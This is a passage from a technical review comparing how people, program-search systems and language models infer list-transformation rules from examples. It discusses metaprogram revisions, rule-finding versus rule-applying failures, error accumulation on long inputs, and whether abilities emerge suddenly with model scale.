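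Writing in Python helped Codex, because Python can reverse a list with `xs[::-1]` and add one up with `sum(xs)`, while the other systems had to build these operations from smaller parts. But Codex had only one attempt per trial, and the researchers cut its answer off at the first line break, so the whole function had to fit on one line. The other systems could test thousands or millions of programs against the examples before answering. Codex might well have scored higher if it could have written several longer programs and discarded the ones that failed.

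Surprisingly, Codex's accuracy on each rule correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than Fleet's (0.38) or the metaprogram learner's (0.32) did. The metaprogram learner was closest to people in how much it learned, but Codex's accuracy better predicted which rules people would find hard. The researchers caution that much of Codex's correlation with people comes from it doing either very well or very badly on many rules. Another likely reason is that Python, like English, has short names for many operations that people find natural.

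### How the metaprogram learner works out F

The metaprogram learner also ends up with an ordinary program, but it searches for a series of revisions that will produce one. Rule and colleagues call such a series a metaprogram. The system has eight kinds of revision, and it needs three of them for F, the rule that repeats every element twice. In the steps below, [x | y] means the list y with x added at the front.

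The search starts from an empty program. The first revision, MemorizeAll, copies the examples into it:

- F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]
- F[6, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5] = [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 0, 5, 5]
- F[9, 2] = [9, 9, 2, 2]

So far this is only a lookup table.

The next revision, Recurse, assumes that F deals with a little of the list and then calls itself on the rest. It has to choose how much of the output belongs to each input element. If it chooses two output elements for each one, the shortest example becomes:

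- F[9, 2] = [9, 9 | F[2]]
- F[2] = [2, 2 | F[]]
- F[] = []

The other examples break up in the same way. Together, the three give twelve small rules like the first two above, and all three examples also give the rule that F of the empty list is empty.

Choosing one output element for each input element instead would have led to a contradiction. The example [9, 2] would leave 2, 2 over at the end, so F[] would have to be [2, 2], but the example [1, 3, 9, 7] would leave 9, 9, 7, 7 over, so F[] would also have to be [9, 9, 7, 7].

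The last revision, AntiUnify, lines up similar rules, keeps what they share, and puts variables where they differ. Take these two:

- F[1 | [3, 9, 7]] = [1, 1 | F[3, 9, 7]]
- F[3 | [9, 7]] = [3, 3 | F[9, 7]]

In both, the first element appears twice, followed by F of the remaining list. AntiUnify replaces the first element with x and the rest with y. Applied to all twelve rules, this leaves a program of two lines:

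- F[] = []
- F[x | y] = [x, x | F y]

The program now works on lists that weren't among the examples. Given [4, 8, 4], it writes 4, 4, calls itself on [8, 4], and returns [4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4].

G needs only MemorizeAll and AntiUnify because nothing in it repeats, but it needs more evidence. In the first two examples of G given earlier, the fourth element of the input happens to be 2, so from those alone AntiUnify would produce a rule that applies only to lists with a 2 in fourth place. The third example has a 3 there, which makes AntiUnify replace the 2 with a variable. This fits the human results, since about half of the participants never learned G and the rest usually needed three to five examples.

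### Why it is faster to search over revisions

A program for F has a length of 32 in the small language. If each of the 32 pieces were a choice between only two options, there would be about 4.3 billion candidates. Three revisions, each chosen from eight options, give only 512, not counting the choices within a revision such as Recurse. The reduction is even greater for G, which has a program of length 62 but needs only two revisions. In 83% of cases, the best metaprogram was at least as simple as the program it produced.

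The revisions also use information that ordinary search ignores. A system like Fleet has to find "write the first element twice" by changing parts of a program at random and checking the results. AntiUnify derives it directly from the repetition visible in the examples.

Looking only for the simplest metaprogram would backfire, because "memorise all the examples" is very simple and gives a useless program. The metaprogram learner therefore weighs the simplicity of both. If P(m) is the prior probability of the metaprogram and P(p) that of the program it produces, then the combined prior is:

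prior ∝ √(P(m) × P(p))

Memorising everything has a high P(m) but a very low P(p), because the resulting program contains every example in full. The system did much worse when Rule and colleagues removed either part of this prior.

When both systems received ten examples at once, the metaprogram learner found better programs on average after 5,000 steps than Fleet did after five million. In the trial-by-trial test, the metaprogram learner kept at least 84% of its rate of acquisition when the budget was cut from 500,000 steps to 5,000, while Fleet's rate fell sharply. Even with 20 steps per trial, the metaprogram learner performed within the human range.

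Rule and colleagues compare these numbers with human thinking time. A quarter of people's answers took longer than 29.5 seconds, which is enough time for roughly 3,000 to 6,000 mental steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each takes between half a second and a second. Fleet's 500,000 steps are implausible for a person at either speed. However, a single use of AntiUnify counts as one step but may compare dozens of rules, so the difference in effort is probably smaller than the difference in step counts.

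The choice of revisions also limits what the system can learn. It found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive rules in 97% of its runs, but recursive solutions to recursive rules in only 34%. It got every trial wrong on 12 of the 100 rules, and all 12 involve recursion. They include reversing a list, summing it and finding its largest element, which most people learn easily. The Recurse revision can only put new elements in front of whatever the next call returns. F needs exactly that, but reversal puts each element at the end, and summing produces a number, so there is no list to add elements to.

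The researchers also say they chose the 100 rules mostly to suit the kinds of reasoning their system can use. That choice is reasonable for testing whether revisions help, since Fleet had to learn the same rules, but it makes the results weaker evidence that people learn this way. The large gap between people and the system on sums and reversals suggests that people have other methods, or at least a larger set of revisions.

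### Language models on all 250 rules

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more reliable by giving them a library of rules that the models had written themselves. Both models had seen code in training. The method, Hypotheses-to-Theories, starts by having the model answer training questions and state every rule that it uses. The researchers then compute:

confidence of a rule = correct answers that used the rule / all answers that used the rule

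If a rule appears in ten answers and seven of them are correct, its confidence is 0.7. Rules that appear often enough and have high enough confidence go into the library. The prompt for the test questions includes this library, and the model looks up rules in it instead of inventing them each time.

A list-function puzzle has only one hidden rule, so the library is a shortlist of possible descriptions of that rule. Zhu and colleagues split each puzzle's examples into training and validation sets in 20 different ways, which gave the model many chances to state the rule correctly. The library improved accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases across list functions, family relationships and arithmetic in unusual number bases. On all three tasks, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples doubled.

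The library can only contain rules that the model sometimes gets right, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start with at least 20% accuracy. A stronger model can supply the rules instead. On the family problems, GPT-3.5 scored 21% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, 38% with its own library and 48% with one from GPT-4.

More recently, *Heuristic Classification of Thoughts Prompting (HCoT)* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on all 250 rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are general-purpose models, while DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The training data for all three included large amounts of code. For each rule, the model saw eight examples and had to give the outputs for eight new inputs. The table shows the share of rules each model solved, presumably by getting all eight answers right.

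| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 34.8% | 60.4% | 76.0% |
| Think step by step | 36.8% | 60.4% | 73.2% |
| Imagine three experts discussing it | 34.8% | 64.4% | 54.4% |
| Best version with solution templates | 43.2% | 71.2% | 81.2% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. With examples alone, DeepSeek-R1 solved 190 rules, 39 more than DeepSeek-V3 and 103 more than GPT-4o. Asking R1 to think step by step didn't help, perhaps because it already did so. With the imaginary experts, it solved 54 fewer rules.

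The last row of the table needs more caution. Lin and colleagues wrote up to 24 templates by hand, such as "return the element at a fixed position", and asked the model to choose one and fill in the details. They based the original 16 on the list-function tasks themselves. One template is almost a complete answer, since it deletes the first two or last two elements if they are identical, and the dataset contains exactly that rule. DeepSeek-R1 also improved by only 13 rules, and the table shows the best of five versions. Chance alone could move a score based on 250 rules by about five percentage points in either direction. The scores with examples only are therefore the better measure of what the models can do by themselves.

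Even those scores are out of date. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the best ones could probably now score well above 76%.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a score.

| Study | Rules | Examples available | Feedback during the test | Main score |
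|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colleagues | 100 | none at first, rising to 10 | correct answer after each trial | raw accuracy and speed of acquisition |
| Zhu and colleagues | 250, in three subsets | 16 | none | average over the subsets |
| Lin and colleagues | 250 | 8 | none | share of rules solved |

Comparisons within a single study are mostly sound. Fleet and the metaprogram learner searched the same space of programs for the same number of steps. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same prompts and examples. Codex and the human participants had the same trials and scoring, although Codex was limited to one line and people could learn from their earlier mistakes.

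DeepSeek-R1's 76% can't be compared directly with the human average of 52%, because the human figure includes the first guess, made before seeing any examples, and all the trials on which the person was still working out the rule. Someone who needs three examples and then makes no mistakes gets 8 of 11 trials right, or 73%. Lin and colleagues start testing only after eight examples, so the same person would get full marks on their test.

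Other differences favour the people. The 100 rules were easier for them than the rest of the dataset. They averaged 46% over all 250 rules, which implies about 42% on the other 150. They also didn't need eight correct answers in a row, so an occasional slip or typing error lowered their scores only slightly.

The closest human equivalent to the newer scores is the share of rules that at least half of the participants learned within eight trials, which was 54% in the first sample and 80% in the replication. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76%, near the top of that range, on harder rules and a stricter test, so it probably matches or beats the typical person. GPT-4o scored 35%, well below the range, though the harder rules and stricter test account for some of the gap. Both conclusions assume that the rules weren't in the models' training data.

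Rule and colleagues have published the human results, so a direct comparison wouldn't require new participants. Anyone could give a current model the same eleven trials, with the same feedback and a blind first guess.

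## Do models fail at finding the rule or at applying it?

On short lists, models fail mostly at finding the rule. On long inputs and procedures with many steps, they also fail at applying it, even when given exact instructions. Researchers separate the two failures by asking the model for its rule and having a computer apply it, or by giving the model the rule and checking whether it can apply it.

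### Propose, test and refine

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, asked models to state their rules. Their main model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, which had seen plenty of code in training. For each of the 250 rules in the List Functions dataset, it saw eight examples and then faced eight new inputs. The method works like this:

1. Show the model the examples and ask for N possible rules in English.
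2. Have the model translate each rule into a Python program.
3. Run each program on the examples and give the rule a score, which is the share of the examples that its program reproduces.
4. Keep the rule with the highest score. If it reproduces every example, stop.
5. Otherwise, show the model the examples that the rule got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs, and go back to step 1. Give up after T rounds.

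The program for the last rule kept then computes the answers for the new inputs. In the table, N is 5 and T is 3 unless the row describes a simpler setup.

| Method | Raw accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| Majority vote over five direct answers | 65.0% | 38.0% |
| One proposed rule, run as a program | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Best of five proposed rules, run as a program | 62.4% | 52.4% |
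| Full loop, run as a program | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Full loop, but GPT-4 tests and applies the rules itself | 67.4% | 52.0% |

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got all eight outputs right for 99 rules and 42% of the outputs right for the other 151. When it instead wrote down a single rule for Python to apply, it got all eight right for 106 rules but only 16% of the outputs right for the rest. The higher raw accuracy of direct answering therefore comes from rules that GPT-4 only partly solved.

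A program does the same thing to every input, so a wrong program is right only where its rule happens to agree with the correct one. A model that answers directly can treat each input differently. It may copy the pattern of a similar example, or it may know the rule and slip. If random slips were the main problem, a majority vote should have removed many of them, but the vote solved only 95 rules. (The vote needed more random sampling, which may have added some errors of its own.)

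The full loop solved 153 rules. Python executes code exactly, so nearly all of the other 97 failures came from not finding the rule, though a few may have come from mistranslating a rule into code. When GPT-4 tested and applied the rules itself instead of using Python, it solved 130, or 23 fewer. On these short lists, GPT-4 therefore lost about four times as many rules by failing to find them as by testing and applying them badly.

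### When a model applies its own rules

Qiu and colleagues also asked each model to apply the rules it had settled on to the new inputs. GPT-4 did worse than Python on all four kinds of puzzle they tried. The biggest drop was on MiniSCAN, where the solver has to work out a small grammar that turns made-up words into sequences of colour names. Task accuracy there fell from over 80% to almost zero. Applying such a grammar is recursive, since one phrase can contain another.

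The losses on list functions were smaller. GPT-3.5 solved 89 functions when Python applied the rules it had stated, and 60 when the model applied them itself. Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, solved 90 and 62. When the models answered without stating a rule, GPT-3.5 solved 69 and Claude 2 solved 61. So stating the rule clearly helped these two models only when Python applied it.

GPT-3.5's raw accuracy fell by about an eighth when it, rather than Python, produced the outputs. If every output had been equally likely to go wrong, GPT-3.5 would still have gotten all eight outputs right on only a third of the rules that its programs had solved. It did so on about two-thirds, so the slips must have been concentrated on certain rules.

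GPT-4 also had trouble applying rules to longer lists. Qiu and colleagues kept the original examples but used the true rules to generate longer test lists. GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply when it answered directly, but much less when Python ran its rules, because a program that correctly reverses five elements usually works on fifty.

### Noisy examples and unfamiliar symbols

Qiu and colleagues also tested how models handle incorrect examples by changing one or two numbers in the outputs of some of the eight examples. The table gives task accuracy.

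| Model and method | No bad examples | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one proposed rule | 42.4% | 38.8% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-3.5, full loop | 35.6% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude 2, full loop | 36.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

A single bad example hardly affected GPT-4 when it proposed one rule and stopped. With the full loop, one bad example more than halved the scores of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 and substantially lowered GPT-4's. The loop probably caused these drops, because it reports the bad example as a failure and prompts the model to fix it. Warning GPT-4 that some examples might be wrong recovered only part of its loss. People also did worse with bad examples, though their scores fell by a smaller proportion.

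The way models revise their rules makes this worse. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a rule with an exception instead of starting again. In one case, it first proposed removing every 2 from the list, then revised the rule to remove 6 if the list contained one and otherwise to remove 2. A model that revises like this can't recover from a first guess that was entirely wrong, and it will add an exception to account for a typo.

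Unfamiliar symbols had a milder effect. When made-up words replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN, the task accuracy of GPT-4's first proposed rule fell from 46% to 38%. With the full loop, GPT-3.5's task accuracy fell from 8% to 3%. The grammar was the same in both versions, so a model that fully separated the rule from its symbols would have scored the same on both.

### Reversing a list

If a model knows the rule, its errors must come from applying it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* with prompts that began with "reverse the list" and then listed everyday nouns. They gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 four solved examples with three to five items. They also trained T5, a much smaller Google model with 220 million parameters, on 1,000 examples with up to five items. They then tested both models on lists of up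 to 30 items.

GPT-3 did poorly on lists longer than about 20 items. T5 failed on lists longer than those in its training examples, often returning only part of the list.

Copying went better, except when the digits repeated. GPT-3 could copy 80 random digits almost perfectly but became unreliable when copying the same digit more than about 30 times. T5 copied seven random digits almost perfectly but scored only 78% on five identical ones. Qian and colleagues suspect that the models keep their place by matching the last few digits they wrote against the input. This is easy in 8 3 9 4, where each digit appears only once, but in 2 2 2 2 every position looks the same, so the model has to count. Reversing is harder still, because the distance between an item and its copy changes with every item.

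Labelling each item with a letter, as in "A bike, B cat", let T5 copy repeated digits perfectly at the lengths it had trained on, but barely helped it reverse longer lists. In another approach, the model wrote a series of actions such as "move left", "check for the end" and "copy" instead of the reversed list, and a cursor outside the model kept track of the position. With 15 examples of up to five items, both models then reversed every test list correctly, up to 30 items.

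### A formula for mistakes on long lists

Newer models can reverse much longer lists, but they still fail when the lists get long enough. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how accuracy falls with length in three reasoning models in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Only one or two tokens matter at each step of a reversal, but the model also gives a little weight to all the others, and the small errors this causes add up.

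Their model of the process has three parts. The error can point in q directions, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. In each direction, the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a width σc that grows in proportion to the list's length c. The answer is right as long as the squared length of the largest error stays below a threshold, τ². Writing r for qσ²/τ², the accuracy is:

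a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so the accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. The term rc² is the average squared error as a fraction of the threshold.

For DeepSeek-R1, the best fit on list reversal is r = 0.000227 and q = 4.2. With 50 elements, rc² is 0.57, so the average squared error is well below the threshold, and the formula gives an accuracy of 87%. With 100 elements, rc² is 2.27 and the formula gives 21%. The table compares these accuracies with those R1 would have if it were equally accurate at 50 elements but made errors independently on each element.

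| List length | DeepSeek-R1, fitted formula | DeepSeek-R1, independent slips | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 87% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 21% | 76% | 86% |

Raju and Netrapalli found near-perfect accuracy up to some length and then a steep fall, whereas independent mistakes would make accuracy decline steadily from the start. Lists in the List Functions dataset have at most 15 elements, far below that length, so R1 should almost never make a mistake when reversing one. Its failures on that dataset therefore probably come mostly from not finding the rule, unless other rules are much harder to apply than reversal.

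The same formula fits most of the eight tasks tested, including several where the prompt spelled out the whole method. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The prompt told the model how to work out which disc to move at every step, so it didn't have to find the rule, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Labeling the digits reduced errors in multiplication. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to attach a label to each digit, the length at which the average squared error reaches the threshold rose from about 7 digits to about 16.

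The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli think the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers, and the formula did fit once they forced the model to use a single method. Their explanation in terms of attention is less well supported than the curve, because they inferred it from the models' outputs and a version of the formula in which errors accumulate more slowly fits the data about equally well.

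### Following a machine step by step

Reversal repeats one simple operation. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, built Turing Machine Bench to test models on arbitrary rules they could not have memorised. Despite the name, it uses tag systems, which are simpler than Turing machines but can compute the same things. A tag system works on a queue of symbols. At each step, the solver reads the first symbol, adds that symbol's replacement to the end of the queue, and deletes the first m symbols.

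In one of their examples, m is 2 and the replacements are A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D.

| Step | First symbol | Added to the end | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | BAEEC |
| 1 | B | D | EECD |
| 2 | E | D | CDD |
| 3 | C | EEEDD | DEEEDD |

The process stops when fewer than two symbols remain, which here takes 18 steps. The benchmark has 100 such systems, each run for up to 30 steps. The prompt includes one worked example, and the model must write out the queue after every step. The table gives the average accuracy over all steps, a weighted average that counts later steps more, and the share of systems that the model completed without a mistake.

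| Model | Average over steps | Later steps count more | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 96.2% | 94% |
| Grok 3 | 94.6% | 92.4% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1% | 78.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2% | 63.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7% | 45.7% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 37.1% | 30.5% | 7% |

Every model got worse as the steps went on, since one wrong symbol usually makes everything after it wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored above 90% at step 30. Wu and colleagues then ran it on ten systems for up to 1,000 steps, and it failed on all ten, somewhere between step 16 and step 683. Replacing the letters with numbers, Greek letters or symbols such as @ and # made most models' scores fluctuate, but Gemini's stayed high.

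DeepSeek-V3 did far better here than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 solved many more list functions in the study by Lin and colleagues. This could mean that R1 is better at finding rules and V3 at following them. But Wu and colleagues normally limited answers to 16,384 tokens, which may have cut off reasoning models like R1 and o3-mini before they finished.

The benchmark's correlation with other tests also depends on which models are included. Across 12 leading models, Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the share of systems completed without mistakes and the average score on three tests of mathematics and science. Across all 35 models in their results, the correlation is about 0.52. The 12 don't include o3-mini, which had one of the best averages on the three tests but completed only 7% of the systems.

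Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, had a model simulate Turing machines, which, like P3 programs, have a tape and a moving pointer. They generated 116 random machines and broke each move into seven instructions, such as "find the current state" and "look up the matching line in the table". The model made one move at a time, and the run ended at its first mistake.

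All four models tested (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) became much less accurate after about 20 moves. Gemini did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still free of mistakes by move 60. An error rate of just over 2% per move would be enough to cause that. Lima and colleagues used default settings, and stronger models have come out since, so these results aren't the limit of what models can do today.

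Lima and colleagues ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation in the prompt and once with only the instructions and the current tape. The short prompt worked worse, but it should have worked better if irrelevant text causes the errors, as Raju and Netrapalli propose. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier moves helped by serving as worked examples. That help may have outweighed the extra noise.

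### Prose, simulated code and real code

The loop that Qiu and colleagues used changes two things at once, because the model writes code instead of a direct answer and a computer runs it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by comparing three ways of solving the same problem:

- **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language and may not use code.
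- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, then works out by itself what the program would output.
- **Real code:** a computer runs that same program.

One study tested six models on 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. Each task included a statement of the problem, so the models didn't have to infer a rule from examples. The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they simulated running code, and 48.8% when a computer ran the code. Simulating the code gained only 0.15 percentage points over prose, well within the margin of error, so almost all of the 31.6-point benefit of code came from having a computer run it.

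In 51% of attempts, the model wrote a program that didn't give the right answer. In another 33%, the program was right but the model got the wrong answer when simulating it. So when the program was correct, the model worked out its output only about a third of the time. When the program was wrong, simulating it almost never led to the right answer.

All three methods scored zero on ten of the tasks, including some sorting tasks, even though a few lines of Python can sort a list. The answer format or the scoring probably caused these zeros, so the low scores need some caution. The zeros lower every method's score, but they can't explain why real code did so much better on the remaining tasks.

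The gap is smaller for newer models. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.4 scored 43% with prose, 41% with simulated code and 54% with real code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53%, 73% and 78%. Its last two scores aren't comparable with the first because they leave out more than half of the 350 problems, apparently those whose answers the scoring software couldn't read.

### Does a slip mean the model hasn't understood the rule?

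Someone who loses their place while reversing a hundred digits still knows what reversing means. If the same is true of models, their execution errors are weak evidence of whether they understand a rule, and a score based only on final outputs will underestimate their understanding on long inputs.

The Tower of Hanoi result supports this view, because the model was given the complete method and still failed in the way we would expect from accumulated noise. The correct programs that models wrote and then couldn't follow also support it. But a correct program is stronger evidence of understanding for some rules than for others. A model may have seen thousands of sorting programs in training and could write one from memory. It is much less likely to have seen a program for a rule like G, which picks out certain elements and inserts a 4, so a program for G that works on new lists is good evidence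 that the model found the rule in the examples.

But some of these errors don't look like occasional slips. A person who can copy 8 3 9 4 would find 2 2 2 2 even easier. T5's trouble with repeated digits suggests that instead of learning to copy, it learned a matching trick that usually gives the same result. GPT-4's near-total failure to apply its own MiniSCAN grammars is also hard to explain as occasional slips. The failed majority vote is less decisive than it seems, because in Raju and Netrapalli's model the error depends on the input, so a language model could make the same mistake every time it is given the same list.

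A better test is whether accuracy depends on things that shouldn't matter to someone following the rule. Longer lists give anyone more chances to make a mistake, but repeated digits and unfamiliar symbols shouldn't make reversing or copying much harder. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro does well on tag systems, where changing the alphabet made little difference, but less well on addition, where it seems to use different methods for numbers of different lengths.

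## How does performance change with model size?

In 2022, language models' scores on list functions and on programs in the P3 language rose gradually with model size. On some related tasks, such as sorting words, small models stayed near chance and scores jumped at larger sizes. Exact-match scoring can produce such jumps because it hides progress until a model gets nearly every symbol right. Larger models also don't always do better. Given only the witness sets of 300 P3 programs, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored twice as high as the largest.

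### How BIG-bench tasks changed with scale

BIG-bench, released in 2022, is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. It includes list functions and P3 programs, and its results cover models with 2 million to 540 billion parameters.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted 210 of these tests by how scores changed with scale. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' curve would not predict it. Two of the researchers judged the curves and agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

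| Change with scale | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | list functions, P3 programs, counting objects |
| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 | word sorting, repeat-copy logic |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 | computer-science algorithms |
| Near chance for every model | 45 | program synthesis, key-value maps, tracking shuffled objects, multistep arithmetic |
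| Anything else | 40 | bracket matching |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. In repeat-copy logic, the model follows instructions about which words to repeat and how often. In bracket matching, where the model must close a sequence of open brackets, models beat chance but larger ones weren't reliably better. The labels describe only the shape of each curve, so "smooth improvement" doesn't mean the large models were good at list functions.

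Scale here mainly means the computation used in training. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took about eight times as much computation to train as the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. But PaLM also had more code and more languages in its training data than LaMDA, and it processed numbers one digit at a time. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models didn't, although it was smaller than both and took less computation to train. The computer-science algorithms task isn't one of the 14, so presumably only the largest PaLM beat chance on it.

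Averaging may explain why performance jumps on word sorting but improves smoothly on list functions. The List Functions dataset has 250 rules of very different difficulty. If models learned each rule suddenly, but at a different size, the average would still rise gradually. Word sorting has only one rule, so a jump would be visible.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers. This fits the results for tasks labelled "multi-step" or "computer code", where every model stayed near chance on a high share of tasks. But performance jumped on fewer arithmetic tasks than the researchers expected, and they found no clear pattern in which kinds of task show jumps.

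Large gaps between model sizes also make improvements look more sudden. GPT-3's two largest versions have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with no version in between, so a score that would have risen steadily across that range appears as a single jump.

### What exact match does to a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps in performance come from the scoring. If the correct answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.90^10 ≈ 35% of the time. At 0.99 per symbol, that rises to about 90%.

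| Chance of getting each symbol right | One-symbol answer | Three-symbol answer | Ten-symbol answer | Average mistakes in ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 34% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 51% | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 0.1 |

To be scored correct, a model has to get one symbol right for the P3 program `o`, but ten for `[oo>]`, which prints every bit twice, if the input has five bits. A model that got 80% of symbols right on both would score 80% on the first program and 11% on the second.

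To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, −log p, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. In their example, c is a constant, α is negative and L is the length of the answer:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss per token)

Suppose α is −0.5, so that the loss falls to about a third with every tenfold increase in size, and that a model with 1 billion parameters gets half its symbols right. Models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters would then get 80% and 93% of symbols right. The three models would get 0.1%, 11% and 50% of ten-symbol answers completely right, which looks like a new ability even though the loss fell smoothly.

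Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. Low accuracy can also go undetected on a small test, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. On larger tests, even the smallest models scored above chance.

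On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the jumps that Wei labelled appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading, both of which are all-or-nothing. This is limited evidence that the grading causes the jumps, because the percentage doesn't account for how many of the tasks use those two measures. Better evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

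### Do any jumps remain?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were flat. So the small models were improving in ways the scores didn't show, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued. But on the three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores jumped.

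They also rescored three writing tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for answers that resemble the correct one, and the jumps remained. They left out repeat-copy logic because partial credit makes little sense when the task is to produce exactly the right words in order.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU and a version of ROUGE are themselves sharp. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In simulations, both measures fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly. This weakens the partial-credit evidence, though the simulations didn't include BLEURT.

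Evidence for real thresholds is stronger on other tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until their average loss on the training text fell below about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, which suggests that size matters mostly because it lowers the loss. However, none of the study's 12 datasets involved list functions or bit strings.

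Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied counting and addition, which are closer to list and bit-string tasks. They trained small models from scratch on one of these tasks, not on natural language, and repeated the training hundreds of times with different random starting points. To test length generalisation, they trained the counting models on lengths up to 30 and tested them on length 60. They trained the addition models on lengths up to 35 and tested them on length 40.

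At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer inputs and one that mostly couldn't. Once models were big enough to learn the task at all, their probability of being in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on chance. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. On counting, average accuracy fell as size increased over some ranges, although the successful models kept improving.

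A jump in performance between two versions of GPT-3 could come from their difference in size or from how those particular training runs happened to go. Almost every result about large models has this problem, because training one costs too much to repeat hundreds of times.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, argues that scoring explains some jumps in performance but not all. It is still unclear whether scoring explains the jumps on word sorting and repeat-copy logic. Exact-match scoring would make improvement on both tasks look more sudden than it is, but the rescoring experiments covered arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, not these two tasks.

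### Four sizes of GPT-3 on P3 programs

The GPT-3 study of P3 programs used all four versions OpenAI offered. Schaeffer and colleagues give the sizes as 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The table shows raw accuracy at temperature 0, with every program weighted equally. These figures were calculated from the results in the supplement by Jaimovitch-López and colleagues.

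| Parameters | 8 programs: witness set | 8 programs: two more examples | 8 programs: five more | 300 programs: witness set | 300 programs: two more examples | 300 programs: five more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 27% | 33% | 40% | 22% | 28% | 29% |
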